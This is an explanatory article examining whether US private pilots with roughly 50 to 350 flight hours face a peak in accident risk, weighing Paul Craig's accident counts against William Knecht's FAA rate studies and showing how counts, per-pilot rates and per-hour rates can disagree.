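# The accident peak among private pilots with a few hundred flight hours

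## Private flying, flight hours and how accidents are counted

The flight instructor Paul Craig calls the period from about 50 to about 350 flight hours the "killing zone". Many pilots believe it is the most dangerous part of a private pilot's career. If they are right, pilots become more dangerous before they become safer, which is odd, since practice should help from the start. Whether this happens depends partly on what the rules let a pilot do at each stage and, more than one might expect, on what the number of accidents is divided by.

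Pilots measure experience in total flight hours, which include every hour logged since the first lesson, even those flown with an instructor. This measure is crude because an hour circling the home airfield on a calm morning counts as much as an hour over mountains at night.

Private flying is part of general aviation, which is civil flying other than airline and charter service, mostly in light aircraft. Some sources use a broader definition. *The Richard G. McSpadden Report*, the source of yearly United States accident rates from the Air Safety Institute of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), covers all flying except that of the armed services and scheduled airlines. Its figures therefore include charter flights, crop-dusting, police work and helicopter lifting jobs. The institute also publishes separate figures for non-commercial airplanes, which better reflect private flying.

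### From the first lesson to paid flying

An American student pilot begins with an instructor aboard. *§ 61.87 Solo requirements for student pilots*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the instructor to test the student before the first solo flight on the rules, the local airport and the aircraft, and to go through every wrong answer with the student. For a single-engine airplane, the student must also have practiced 15 groups of maneuvers and procedures, including crosswind landings, recovery from a stall (the wing losing its lift) and approaches with a simulated engine failure. The instructor then signs the student's logbook for that make and model of aircraft. The signature is good for 90 days, and flying solo at night requires further training and a separate signature.

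Student pilots who fly solo are alone in the airplane, but their instructor still largely decides whether they go. Before a solo cross-country flight, the instructor must review the student's planning, judge that the student can make the flight safely in the known conditions, and sign the logbook again, according to the *Student Pilot Training and Limits* page (2016) of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US flying. An instructor can approve repeated flights over one route in advance. The eCFR's *§ 61.89 General limitations* also forbids students to carry passengers, to fly for pay or on business, to fly in visibility below 3 statute miles by day or 5 at night, or to fly where they can't see the surface. Students must also obey any other limits the instructor writes in the logbook.

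The private pilot certificate ends that arrangement. The eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* sets the legal minimum for a single-engine airplane at 40 hours, including at least 20 with an instructor and 10 solo. Students who complete an approved course at a Part 142 certificated training center need only 35. Most people take longer, and the usual rule of thumb is about 65 hours, which would put a typical new private pilot inside Craig's band on the day of the practical test. The minimum includes only three hours at night, three hours of flying by instruments alone, and five hours of solo cross-country flying, with one trip of at least 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometers).

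A new private pilot has more freedom than a student, and may carry passengers and fly without an instructor's approval. The student's special visibility limits no longer apply, though the ordinary weather rules for visual flight still do. The remaining restrictions in the eCFR's *§ 61.113 Private pilot privileges and limitations* are mostly about money. A private pilot may not carry people or goods for pay, or take pay for flying, and must cover at least an equal share of the fuel, oil, airport charges and rental when carrying passengers. Exceptions include charity flights and flying that is incidental to the pilot's own job. A few exceptions depend on experience, such as the one that lets an aircraft salesman with 200 hours demonstrate an airplane to a buyer, but for an ordinary weekend trip the basic privileges are the same at 41 hours as at 4,000. One explanation of the killing zone is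 based on this change from supervised flights to harder ones that nobody checks.

A new private pilot normally flies visually, keeping the airplane level and on course by looking outside. In cloud or fog, the pilot has to tell which way is up from the instruments alone, and flying this way requires an instrument rating. FLYING's *How to Meet Instrument Rating Requirements* lists the main prerequisites: a private certificate, 50 hours of cross-country flying as pilot in command (the person responsible for the flight), and 40 hours of real or simulated instrument time. The private course includes only three hours of instrument time. Pilots without the rating are supposed to stay where they can see, and those who carry on into cloud and have an accident seldom survive it. The AOPA Air Safety Institute's *Overall Accident Data* lists ten accidents of visual flight into cloud among non-commercial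 airplanes in 2023, all of them fatal. These figures exclude flights into cloud that ended safely, so they don't show that flying into cloud is always fatal.

A commercial certificate allows a pilot to fly for pay. For airplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 61.129 Aeronautical experience* (2025) requires 250 hours, or 190 through an approved Part 142 course. Holders without an instrument rating can't carry paying passengers at night or on cross-country flights of more than 50 nautical miles, and the eCFR's *§ 61.133 Commercial pilot privileges and limitations* requires this limit to appear on their certificates. Both hour thresholds fall inside Craig's band, so the band mixes people who will only fly for pleasure with people building hours toward a job, and the two groups probably fly quite differently.

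### What counts as an accident

Everyday speech is looser about accidents than the law is. Under the eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an aircraft accident happens between the moment anyone boards intending to fly and the moment everyone has got off, and it has to involve a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An injury is fatal if the person dies within 30 days. A serious injury is one that

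- puts the person in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within a week;
- breaks a bone, other than a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose;
- causes severe bleeding, or severe damage to nerves, muscles or tendons;
- involves an internal organ; or
- involves second- or third-degree burns, or burns to more than 5 percent of the body.

Damage is substantial if it weakens the aircraft's structure or impairs how it flies, and would normally require a major repair. Under this definition, if an aircraft's only engine fails and the pilot lands safely in a field, the event is not an accident as long as nobody is hurt and only the engine is damaged. A landing that damages only the wheels and a wingtip is not an accident either.

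A fatal accident is one with at least one fatal injury. The rule doesn't define "serious accident", because it grades injuries rather than accidents, so the phrase most naturally means an accident in which someone is seriously injured or dies. Researchers can define it differently, and their results may change when they do. Fatal accidents can be counted more reliably because classifying them takes little judgment, but there are far fewer of them, so dividing them into narrow ranges of flight hours gives noisy results.

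### The overall fatal accident rate

The newest national figures come from the AOPA institute's 36th McSpadden Report, published on November 19, 2026, which covers 2024. General aviation had 0.57 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours that year, or about one per 175,000 hours, down from 0.65 per 100,000 in 2023, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026). Of the 1,064 accidents in 2024, 164 were fatal. Non-commercial airplanes alone had a higher fatal accident rate of 0.64, with 139 fatal accidents.

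The trend is downward, but it's easy to exaggerate. The AOPA Air Safety Institute put the rate for general aviation as a whole at 0.76 in 2017 and 0.88 in 2019, and it has fallen every year since. The rate for non-commercial airplanes was higher throughout, at 0.90 in 2017, 1.02 in 2019 and 0.79 in 2022. *Risk by experience*, an anonymous web analysis, adds a 2023 rate of 0.65 to the airplane series and so reports a sudden drop to a record low from a usual range of 0.8 to 1.0. But 0.65 is the rate for all of general aviation, which was also lower in earlier years. Within each series, the fall since 2017 is about a quarter for general aviation as a whole (0.76 to 0.57) and a little more for non-commercial airplanes (0.90 to 0.64).

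The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives rates that differ from AOPA's: 0.71 for fiscal 2023 and an estimated 0.68 for fiscal 2024. Some of the gap may arise because fiscal years don't line up with calendar years and because AOPA leaves out gliders, balloons, gyrocopters and airplanes above 12,500 pounds. *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter from GAJSC, a general aviation safety committee, put the rate for fiscal 2026 at an estimated 0.52 as of August 24. That is encouraging, but it covers only part of the year and does not belong at the end of AOPA's series.

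### Counts, rates per pilot and rates per hour

None of these rates separates new pilots from experienced ones. Doing so requires sorting accidents into bands by the pilot's total flight hours. The bands can then be compared on three measures. The accident count is the number of accidents in a band. The rate per pilot divides that count by the number of pilots in the band, and the rate per hour divides it by the hours they flew. Both rates are meant to account for exposure, the amount of flying during which an accident could have happened.

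Allowing for hours flown can reverse a conclusion even in the national totals. Fatal accidents in US general aviation rose from 187 in 2020 to 202 in 2021, but flying recovered from 22.4 million hours to 26.4 million, so the fatal accident rate fell from 0.83 to 0.77 per 100,000 hours.

With bands of experience the three measures can disagree more thoroughly. Take an invented country with two groups of pilots, over one year:

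| | Pilots with 50–350 hours | Pilots with over 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours each pilot flies that year | 40 | 150 |
| Hours flown by the whole group | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Accident count | 20 | 12 |
| Rate per pilot | 2 per 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 |
| Rate per hour | 5 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 |

The newer pilots have more accidents in total. The veterans have more accidents per pilot, because each of them spends nearly four times as long in the air. Per hour flown, the newer pilots' accident rate is two and a half times the veterans'. All three comparisons are correct. An insurer who sells yearly policies would care about the rate per pilot, while a passenger deciding whether to fly with one of these pilots would want the rate per hour.

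The rate per pilot also depends on how fast people move through a band of flight hours. At 40 hours a year, a pilot takes seven and a half years to get from 50 hours to 350, while someone training full-time for a career could do it far sooner. If each hour is equally dangerous, the second pilot has a higher yearly risk because they fly more. The rate per hour is also limited, because it counts every hour the same regardless of how hard the flying is.

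### Where the numbers come from

The data on accidents, the numerator of the accident rate, are fairly good. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US civil aviation accidents, and its records usually include the pilot's total flight hours. The NTSB takes about two years to determine probable cause, so breakdowns by cause for recent years tend to change as cases close.

From these records, *Risk by experience* collected 3,001 fatal airplane accidents since 2008 in which the pilot's hours were on file, all under Part 91, the general operating rules that cover private flying. Pilots with fewer than 50 hours had 77 of them, those with 1,000 to 2,000 hours had 554, and those with more than 5,000 had 552. The bands differ greatly in width, so these totals can make experience look dangerous. Spreading each band's accidents evenly over its range gives 77 in each of the first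 two 50-hour slices, about 100 per slice from 100 to 350 hours, 68 per slice from 350 to 500, and only about 28 per slice from 1,000 to 2,000. That looks a lot like a killing zone, but it is still only a count of accidents, and more pilots pass through 200 hours than ever reach 2,000.

The denominator of the accident rate, hours flown, comes from the FAA's yearly General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey. According to the AOPA Air Safety Institute, the survey breaks flying down by type of aircraft and purpose of flight, among other things, which is enough to calculate a rate for non-commercial airplanes. But because the survey samples aircraft rather than pilots, it can show how many hours Cessna 172s, a common light airplane, flew in a year, but not how many of those hours had a 100-hour pilot at the controls. According to *Risk by experience*, no public dataset reports flight hours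 by pilot experience. An anonymous website is not the best authority for such a broad claim, though the claim is consistent with how the survey works. Calculating a rate per hour for pilots in Craig's band therefore requires estimating their hours some other way, and the accuracy of the rate depends on that estimate.

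## Paul Craig's accident counts between 50 and 350 hours

Craig's evidence for the killing zone is accident counts. He went through NTSB reports, noted the total flight hours of each pilot who had an accident, and added up the accidents in each band of hours. He could do this without knowing how many pilots there were or how much they flew, so he didn't need the missing data on hours flown. He claims that accidents rise steeply once pilots pass 50 hours, stay high until about 350, and then decline slowly. He attributes this pattern to new pilots' inexperience and unearned confidence.

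Craig counted accidents for three editions of *The Killing Zone* (2001, 2013 and 2026), but the editions don't all cover the same kinds of accident.

### Older versions of the idea

Craig named the zone and set its limits, but others had already suspected that a little experience might make pilots more dangerous. In *Air transport pilot involvement in general aviation accidents*, Salvatore, Stearns and colleagues (1986) cite a 1982 finding by the FAA's Safety Analysis Division that private pilots aged 20 to 25 had an accident rate more than 20 percent higher in a band starting at 101 hours than in the band from 51 to 100 hours. Unlike Craig's counts, these figures are rates, but they cover only one age group and don't show at how many hours the risk falls again.

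Two still earlier accident studies, from the Civil Aeronautics Board and the airplane maker Beechcraft in 1952, compared types of airplane, according to Air Facts' *Carnage in the beginning…*. The board reported 0.90 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for the twin-engine Beech 18, which professionals usually flew, and 10.4 for the Ercoupe, a two-seater designed to resist stalls. The pilots' experience may explain some of that gap, but rates by airplane type can't show a peak at any particular number of flight hours.

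### The first two editions

The first edition of Craig's *The Killing Zone* (2000) carries a 2001 copyright date. In a 2017 comment on the book's Goodreads page, Craig wrote that this edition covers accidents from 1983, when he became a flight instructor, to 1999. *Fly Like A Pro* (2002), an article on StudentPilot.com, appears to contain the same data. Its writer also became an instructor in 1983 and is almost certainly Craig.

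The article's chart covers only fatal accidents involving private and student pilots in single-engine airplanes during their first 1,000 hours of flying. It includes 2,501 accidents over 17 years. Pilots with 50 to 350 hours had 57 percent of them, and pilots with 500 hours or fewer had 1,874.

The zone from 50 to 350 hours makes up 30 percent of the first 1,000 hours, but it has nearly twice that share of the accidents among these pilots. The totals average about 240 accidents for each 50-hour band inside the zone and about 63 for each 50-hour band between 500 and 1,000 hours.

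*Fly Like A Pro* doesn't give the height of each bar. A private pilot who read the book at just over 130 hours reported in a blog post, *Killing Zone* (2007), that the 100-to-150-hour band had by far the most fatal accidents. According to the post, the numbers then dropped sharply until a second spike above 1,000 hours. This is one reader's summary, so it isn't strong evidence. The second spike probably appears because the last bar includes every pilot with more than 1,000 hours.

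Sources give different limits for the zone. The Goodreads description puts it at 40 to 250 hours, and AviatorCast, a flight-training podcast that interviewed Craig, puts the spike at 100 to 350. Craig himself says "from about 50 hours up to about 350 hours" in the quotations published with episode 123 of Sporty's *Pilot's Discretion Podcast*. These seem to be round numbers read off a chart, and there's no reason to think that anything specific happens to a pilot at 350 hours.

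Craig said in a Goodreads comment that he wrote the second edition to see whether the new training initiatives of the 2000s had affected the zone. The edition's data run to 2011.

### The same years in FAA research

William Knecht, a researcher at the FAA's Civil Aerospace Medical Institute, analyzed NTSB records from almost exactly the years of those two editions. In *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2012), he sorted pilots into 100-hour bands and looked for a smooth curve to fit the counts. He included every kind of aircraft outside airline and charter service and separated pilots with an instrument rating from those without one.

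Several curves fitted about equally well. Knecht preferred one in which the expected count in a 100-hour band centered on *x* hours is

A · (ln *x* − δ)^(α−1) · e^(−(ln *x* − δ)/β) / (β^α · Γ(α))

Here A sets the height of the curve, α its shape, β its spread and δ its starting point, while Γ(α) is a constant that depends only on α. The logarithm, ln *x*, is the important part because it produces the shape Craig described. The curve is a fairly even hump on a logarithmic scale, but in ordinary hours it has a steep rise followed by a long tail.

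For fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 among pilots without an instrument rating, Knecht's values are A = 776.3, α = 7.789, β = 0.286 and δ = 2.821. The curve peaks at about 117 hours, where ln *x* = δ + (α − 1)β, with an expected count of about 410 per 100-hour band. By 340 hours the expected count has dropped to 193. The curve fits very closely (R² = 0.994, where 1 is perfect), and its peak matches the blogger's memory of Craig's chart.

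The results for pilots with an instrument rating look quite different. Knecht reports the first two columns of numbers in this table, and the last two follow from his fitted curves.

| Pilots in fatal accidents | Number | Median flight hours | Peak of the curve | Share at 50–350 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instrument rating, 1983–2000 | 1,823 | 340 | about 120 hours | about 50% |
| Instrument rating, 1983–2000 | 831 | 1,135 | about 500 hours | about 5% |
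| No instrument rating, 2001–2011 | 571 | 421 | about 130 hours | about 42% |
| Instrument rating, 2001–2011 | 465 | 1,241 | about 480 hours | about 7% |

The zone is easy to see among pilots without the rating and nearly absent among those with it. This doesn't show that the rating protects pilots, because hardly anyone has had time to earn it by 100 hours. Pilots who earn it also leave the unrated group, which lowers that group's curve at higher hours even if flying is no safer for those who remain. Knecht concluded that the killing zone may be wider than Craig thought.

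Knecht's samples are incomplete. For 1983 to 2000 they contain 2,654 pilots in fatal accidents, at all levels of experience and in all types of aircraft. Craig found 2,501 fatal accidents over nearly the same years in a much narrower group. If the missing records are not a random selection, the percentages could be wrong. Knecht also advised against relying on the curves below 50 hours or above 5,000.

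### The third edition

The third edition of Craig's book came out around the start of 2026. It adds data from 2012 to 2023 and covers all general aviation accidents instead of only the fatal ones, according to General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026). Craig read reports on 12,406 accidents for it, by the count he gave Sporty's, and the pilot was unhurt in 72 percent of them. A peak in total accidents between 50 and 350 hours would therefore not show by itself that fatal accidents also peak there.

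*The Killing Zone* (Craig, 2026) counts 3,588 accidents from 2012 to 2021 among private pilots with up to 1,000 hours, of which 514, or 14.3 percent, were fatal. That is about 51 fatal accidents a year, compared with about 147 a year in the first edition's chart. The two groups don't match exactly, because the first edition's included students and left out twin-engine airplanes. Adding the 41 fatal accidents that students had on solo flights would raise the newer figure only to about 56. Some of the drop may reflect less flying.

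There are now so few fatal accidents that the exact shape of their distribution by flight hours is uncertain. Spread over twenty 50-hour bands, 514 accidents average about 26 per band, and chance alone would typically move a count of that size up or down by about five, so the tallest bar in a chart of fatal accidents could easily be in the wrong place.

Craig's accident counts jump after 50 hours. He writes that the count for 0 to 50 hours is low because so few people become private pilots before 50 hours. Certificate levels also overlap in his wider data, since sport pilots can qualify with 20 hours and recreational pilots with 30, while many people with 50 to 100 hours are still students. He therefore attributes much of the jump, but not all of it, to new pilots flying without an instructor's supervision.

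Craig also concedes that accident counts would "logically" fall at higher hours because fewer private pilots remain there. He points out that private pilots can become commercial pilots after 250 hours. Those who do drop out of a chart of private pilots, even if they still fly the same airplane on weekends.

Together, these two concessions matter more than Craig allows. People become private pilots at around 65 hours and start to leave the group at around 250, so a chart of private pilots' accidents would rise and fall roughly where Craig's counts do even if every hour of flying were equally dangerous.

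### How the width of the bands changes the picture

*Risk by experience*, an anonymous tabulation of 3,001 fatal accidents, includes pilots at every certificate level, so it avoids the problem of pilots changing certificates. Its counts are less reliable than Knecht's, but they are more recent and come in bands that readers can regroup. The last column shows each count divided by the number of 50-hour intervals in its band.

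| Total flight hours | Fatal accidents | Per 50 hours of width |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 77 | 77 |
| 50–100 | 77 | 77 |
| 100–150 | 102 | 102 |
| 150–250 | 195 | 98 |
| 250–350 | 193 | 97 |
| 350–500 | 204 | 68 |
| 500–1,000 | 509 | 51 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 554 | 28 |
| 2,000–5,000 | 538 | 9 |
| Over 5,000 | 552 | no upper limit |

The raw counts rise with experience mostly because the later bands are much wider. The number of accidents per 50 hours of band width levels off between 100 and 350 hours, then falls across the later bands, to 9 between 2,000 and 5,000 hours.

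In bands of 1,000 hours, the counts fall from the start, with 1,357 in the first thousand, 554 in the second and an average of 179 in each of the next three. The hump is hidden because it lies entirely within the first band. So the same accidents can seem to show that danger rises with experience, falls with it, or rises and then falls, depending on the bands. Narrow bands of equal width are best here, because any pilot who passes through them flies the same number of hours in each, and wide bands can hide a peak.

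Even with equal widths, this hump is much gentler than the one in Craig's first edition. The zone averages about 95 accidents per slice, a little under twice the figure for 500 to 1,000 hours, compared with nearly four times in the older chart. Accidents don't jump at 50 hours, since the first two bands have 77 each. They increase at 100 hours, and part of that increase may be chance, because a count of 77 can easily be nine too high or too low. The drop after 350 hours involves more accidents and is harder to attribute to chance, although the real decline is probably smoother than the bands suggest.

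Many students have fewer than 50 hours, but few private pilots do, which is how Craig explains his low first bar. His explanation fits the table that includes students, where accident counts don't jump at 50 hours.

### More deaths than all other periods together

Booksellers' synopsis of the first edition of Craig's *The Killing Zone* (2001) goes further than the claims above, describing the zone as "killing more pilots than all other periods put together". For that to be true, more than about half of fatal accidents would have to happen to pilots with between 50 and 350 hours. The threshold is approximate because a fatal accident doesn't always kill the pilot.

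In *Risk by experience* the zone has 567 of the 3,001 accidents, or 19 percent, while pilots with more than 1,000 hours have 1,644. The comparison with Craig isn't quite fair, because the table includes commercial and airline pilots, some with many thousands of hours, and Craig's chart has none of them. Leaving out everyone above 1,000 hours raises the zone's share to 42 percent, which closes more than half of the gap between 19 percent and Craig's 57. The rest must come from the other differences, such as the earlier years and the restriction to private and student pilots in single-engine airplanes.

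Knecht's data support the same conclusion and are better sourced. In the fitted curves for his two groups combined, about 36 percent of the pilots in fatal accidents had between 50 and 350 hours in 1983–2000, and about 26 percent did in 2001–2011. Only the 1983–2000 group without instrument ratings reaches about half.

The synopsis is accurate about Craig's chart if "all other periods" means the rest of a private or student pilot's first 1,000 hours. It is far from true of pilots in general. Sporty's makes the milder claim that pilots in the zone are involved in more fatal accidents "than anyone else", but whether that is true depends on how the other pilots are grouped. In the anonymous table, pilots with 350 to 1,000 hours had 713 fatal accidents, more than the zone's 567.

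In its description of the 2026 edition, which General Aviation News repeats, the publisher leaves out the comparison of totals and says pilots are at the "greatest risk" of an accident between 50 and 350 hours. That claim is about accident rates, and accident counts alone aren't enough to establish it.

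## Whether the peak survives division by the number of pilots

The simplest way to test Craig's claim is to divide the accidents in each band by the number of pilots in it. William Knecht, the FAA researcher who fitted smooth curves to accident counts in 2012, studied accident rates in *The "killing zone" revisited* (2013), a short article in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, and *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015), a longer FAA report. The curves in the 2015 report do peak, but at about 500 hours for pilots without an instrument rating and about 830 for pilots with one. Part of the peak may exist only because pilots with those totals fly more hours a year than newer pilots do.

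### How closely accidents follow pilots

Knecht's 2012 report gives several reasons why the number of pilots changes with flight hours. Flying is expensive, so few people reach high totals. Pilots build hours at different speeds, and some give up. Airline and charter hours also count toward a pilot's total, so a pilot with 10,000 hours may have spent only a few hundred of them in light aircraft. Knecht's data nevertheless exclude accidents on airline and charter flights.

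The shape of the peak can't show how much of it comes from pilot numbers and how much from risk. Several kinds of curve fitted the accident counts about equally well, so Knecht warned against drawing simple conclusions about causes.

Knecht examined how much of the hump could come from pilot numbers alone. He sorted 832 instrument-rated pilots who had serious or fatal accidents between January 2003 and August 2007 into 100-hour bands, and did the same with accident-free pilots. The two sets of counts had a correlation of .845, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. About 71 percent of the variation in one set (the square of the correlation) therefore goes with variation in the other. Knecht concluded that the falling number of pilots could explain most of the killing zone in accident counts.

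This is a good reason not to treat counts as a measure of danger, but it doesn't rule out a real peak. The correlation covers only instrument-rated pilots, among whom Craig's zone was already barely visible. Knecht's bands run up to 32,500 hours, and many at the top are nearly empty. Both counts are close to zero there, which probably strengthens the correlation. Two counts can also correlate closely while the ratio between them varies widely, and Knecht's fitted accident rate for these pilots varies roughly tenfold.

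### Where the pilots came from

Knecht and Smith (2013) had assembled the pilots for *Effects of Training School Type and Examiner Type on General Aviation Flight*, a comparison of flight schools. They began with 7,342 pilots involved in serious or fatal general aviation accidents over those four and two-thirds years. They needed to know where each pilot had trained, and the FAA's records of that begin in 1995, so the sample contains only people who earned a private certificate from then on. NTSB and FAA records also had no common identification number, and many didn't match. After they removed students, co-pilots and a few others, 1,868 pilots remained, about a quarter of the original number.

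For comparison, the FAA supplied records of 302,685 pilots nationwide, of whom 65,819 had usable data on both flight hours and certification date. Adding the accident pilots to these gives the 67,687 pilots in Knecht's rate study, 39,327 without an instrument rating and 28,360 with one. This total probably counts the accident pilots twice, because Knecht and Smith assumed that the 65,819 already included them. Counting them twice would lower the overall rate by less than 3 percent.

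The data on flight hours are a bigger worry. An accident pilot's hours are the total at the time of the accident. Other pilots' hours come from a form they fill out at medical exams, which private pilots under 40 need only every five years. Knecht and Smith learned that the figures on this form are often estimates, and some pilots reported fewer hours than at their previous exam.

Outdated flight hours also put some pilots in the wrong band. Pilots without an instrument rating averaged 67 hours a year in this sample, enough to move up two bands in three years. Many accident-free pilots therefore had more hours than their last form showed, so the data undercount pilots in the higher bands and overstate their accident rates.

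By contrast, the rate at the lowest hours may be too high. Knecht and Smith dropped every accident-free pilot whose form showed fewer than 45 hours because they assumed these were students. Some were probably private pilots who had last taken a medical exam while learning to fly, and leaving them out raises the rate in the first few bands.

Pilots who had accidents had nearly the same average flight hours as those who didn't. Among pilots without an instrument rating, the averages were 474 and 431 hours, respectively. Knecht and Smith first used total hours as a straight-line predictor of accidents, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = .075). When they plotted the data, they saw that a straight line could not fit it, because the accident rate was low at both ends of the range of hours and higher in the middle.

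### The fitted curve

For each band, Knecht divided the number of accident pilots by the number of all pilots in the band, and then by the 4.65 years of accident data, to get a rate per pilot per year. The first band runs from 45 to 100 hours, and each later band is 100 hours wide.

At high hours these rates jump around because some bands contain only one or two pilots. A single accident can produce a very high rate next to a band with a rate of zero. Knecht tried wider bands, which hardly helped, and a moving average, which blurred the peak. He finally gave each band a weight that depends mainly on how many pilots it contains, and gave empty bands no weight.

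He then fitted the same kind of curve as in 2012 with one addition, a base rate *b* for the risk that remains however experienced the pilot is. At *x* total flight hours, the expected rate is

b + A · (ln *x* − δ)^(α−1) · e^(−(ln *x* − δ)/β) / (β^α · Γ(α))

For pilots without an instrument rating, Knecht's values are A = .0130, α = 64.38, β = .0924, δ = .3648 and b = .0025, and the curve peaks at 503 hours. For instrument-rated pilots, the values are A = .0174, α = 51.35, β = .0890, δ = 2.243 and b = .0011, and the curve peaks at 832 hours.

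The table gives the curve's height at five points, in serious or fatal accidents per 1,000 pilots per year. It also includes an earlier curve that Knecht and Smith fitted to the same accidents without using a base rate.

| Total flight hours | No instrument rating, 2015 curve | No instrument rating, earlier curve | Instrument rating, 2015 curve | Instrument rating, earlier curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
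| 100 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

On the 2015 curve for pilots without an instrument rating, the accident rate more than triples between 100 and 500 hours. It is still rising at 350 hours, where Craig's zone ends, and pilots with about 350 to 730 hours have a higher rate than anyone inside the zone. Knecht's earlier curves for fatal accident counts in this group peaked at 120 or 130 hours. The counts seem to peak there largely because so many pilots have about that many hours.

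Knecht concluded that a killing zone does exist and that relatively high risk may last well beyond 2,000 hours. At 2,000 hours, the 2015 curve for pilots without an instrument rating is still about 60 percent above its base rate, and the curve for instrument-rated pilots is about five times its base rate.

The fit is moderate. The curve accounts for .654 of the weighted variation in rates among pilots without the rating and .775 among those with it. Because bands with more pilots count for more, these figures mostly reflect how well the curve fits at low hours. Knecht considered the curve's predictions fairly reliable only from 45 to 250 hours for pilots without the rating and from 45 to 500 hours for pilots with it, and both peaks lie outside those ranges.

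For pilots without an instrument rating, the earlier and later curves nearly agree up to 500 hours. By 2,000 hours the earlier curve gives more than twice the rate, and it peaks at about 865 hours instead of 503. (For instrument-rated pilots, the earlier curve peaks at about 1,040 hours.) The data therefore support a rise in the rate per pilot from 100 to 250 hours, and probably on to 500, much better than they support any particular peak or length of decline. Knecht called the conclusions tentative because the sample included only a little over 10 percent of US pilots and very few with high hours.

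### Counting pilots at one moment

Knecht argued that dividing by the number of pilots accounts for the falling number of pilots, and that using bands of equal width accounts for exposure. The second point would be correct if the denominator included everyone who passes through a band, since each of them flies 100 hours in it. But Knecht's denominator includes only the pilots whose latest recorded hours put them in the band, and someone who flies a lot passes through a band quickly and is less likely to be counted there.

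Suppose a band holds N pilots at any one time, each of them flies *h* hours a year, and each hour carries a probability λ of an accident. Over T years they fly N × *h* × T hours in the band and have λ × N × *h* × T accidents. Dividing by the N pilots in the snapshot gives

accidents ÷ pilots = T × *h* × λ

The number of accidents per pilot is the number of years observed (T), times the hours each pilot flies per year (*h*), times the accidents per hour (λ). Dividing by T, as Knecht did, leaves *h* × λ, the yearly accident rate per pilot. This rate can rise because each hour becomes more dangerous or because pilots fly more hours, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

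In this invented example, every flight hour is equally dangerous, with 4 accidents per 100,000 hours in each experience band. The newest pilots fly on occasional weekends, those in the middle band are building hours toward a commercial certificate, and the most experienced fly a modest amount regularly.

| | 100–200 hours | 400–500 hours | 1,500–1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours each pilot flies per year | 40 | 120 | 60 |
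| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accidents per 1,000 pilots per year | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Years to cross the band | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Accidents per 1,000 pilots who cross the band | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The yearly accident rate per pilot triples and then halves, which looks just like a killing zone. The peak disappears in the last row, which uses the denominator required for Knecht's argument.

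Knecht recognized part of the problem. He wrote that using the curve to estimate a pilot's risk assumes that all pilots fly the same number of hours per year. He said this assumption is false for any individual and can be safely ignored only where large samples dampen random variation. But a large sample evens out only random differences between pilots. If pilots with 500 hours generally fly more per year than pilots with 100, a larger sample will reproduce that difference more precisely.

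The same assumption affects Knecht's method for adding up one pilot's risk over time. He divides the height of the curve by 100 to get the risk for each hour, combines the hours, and converts the result to a yearly figure. For an instrument-rated pilot who went from 347 to 633 hours in 861 days, this gives about a 1 percent chance of a serious or fatal accident per year. But the curve gives accidents per pilot per year, so dividing by 100 is right only if pilots fly 100 hours a year. Instrument-rated pilots in the sample averaged about 275 hours a year, which would make the risk per hour little more than a third of Knecht's figure.

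Knecht's totals show how much the choice of denominator can matter. Instrument-rated pilots had slightly more accidents per pilot, about 6.3 per 1,000 per year against 5.7 for the others. Per hour flown, pilots without the rating had 3.7 times as many, 8.5 per 100,000 hours against 2.3. Knecht estimated yearly hours by doubling what pilots reported for the previous six months. The true gap in private flying is probably smaller, because the hours of instrument-rated pilots include airline and charter flying and the accidents don't. Still, the difference in yearly hours may explain why instrument-rated pilots seemed to have more accidents even after an adjustment for total flight hours, a result Knecht and Smith found "somewhat vexing".

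### Pilots who qualified after 1995

Knecht did not publish yearly flying hours for each band, but the way Knecht and Smith built the sample makes it very likely that yearly flying rises with total hours. Everyone in the sample had qualified in 1995 or later, so by August 2007 nobody had been a private pilot for 13 years. Someone who qualified at 65 hours and then flew 20 hours a year could have reached only about 320 hours in total. People who fly little therefore stay in the lower bands.

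Another invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose equal numbers of pilots qualify each year for 12 years, all at 60 hours. Half then fly 20 hours a year and half fly 100, and both groups have 8 accidents per 100,000 hours. The slow flyers take five years to cross a 100-hour band and the fast flyers take one, so after 12 years there are five slow flyers for every fast one between 100 and 300 hours. Pilots in that range fly an average of 33 hours a year and have 2.7 accidents per 1,000 pilots a year. No slow flyer has passed 300 hours, so everyone above that point flies 100 hours a year, and the rate is 8 accidents per 1,000 pilots a year.

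The rate per pilot triples at 300 hours even though every hour is equally dangerous. Knecht's curve for pilots without an instrument rating rises by a similar factor, from 2.9 at 100 hours to 9.5 at 500. Real pilots accumulate hours at many different speeds, which would turn the sudden step into a gradual climb. A sample like this one could therefore produce a rise of about this size even if danger per hour stayed constant as pilots gained experience, though this doesn't prove that it does.

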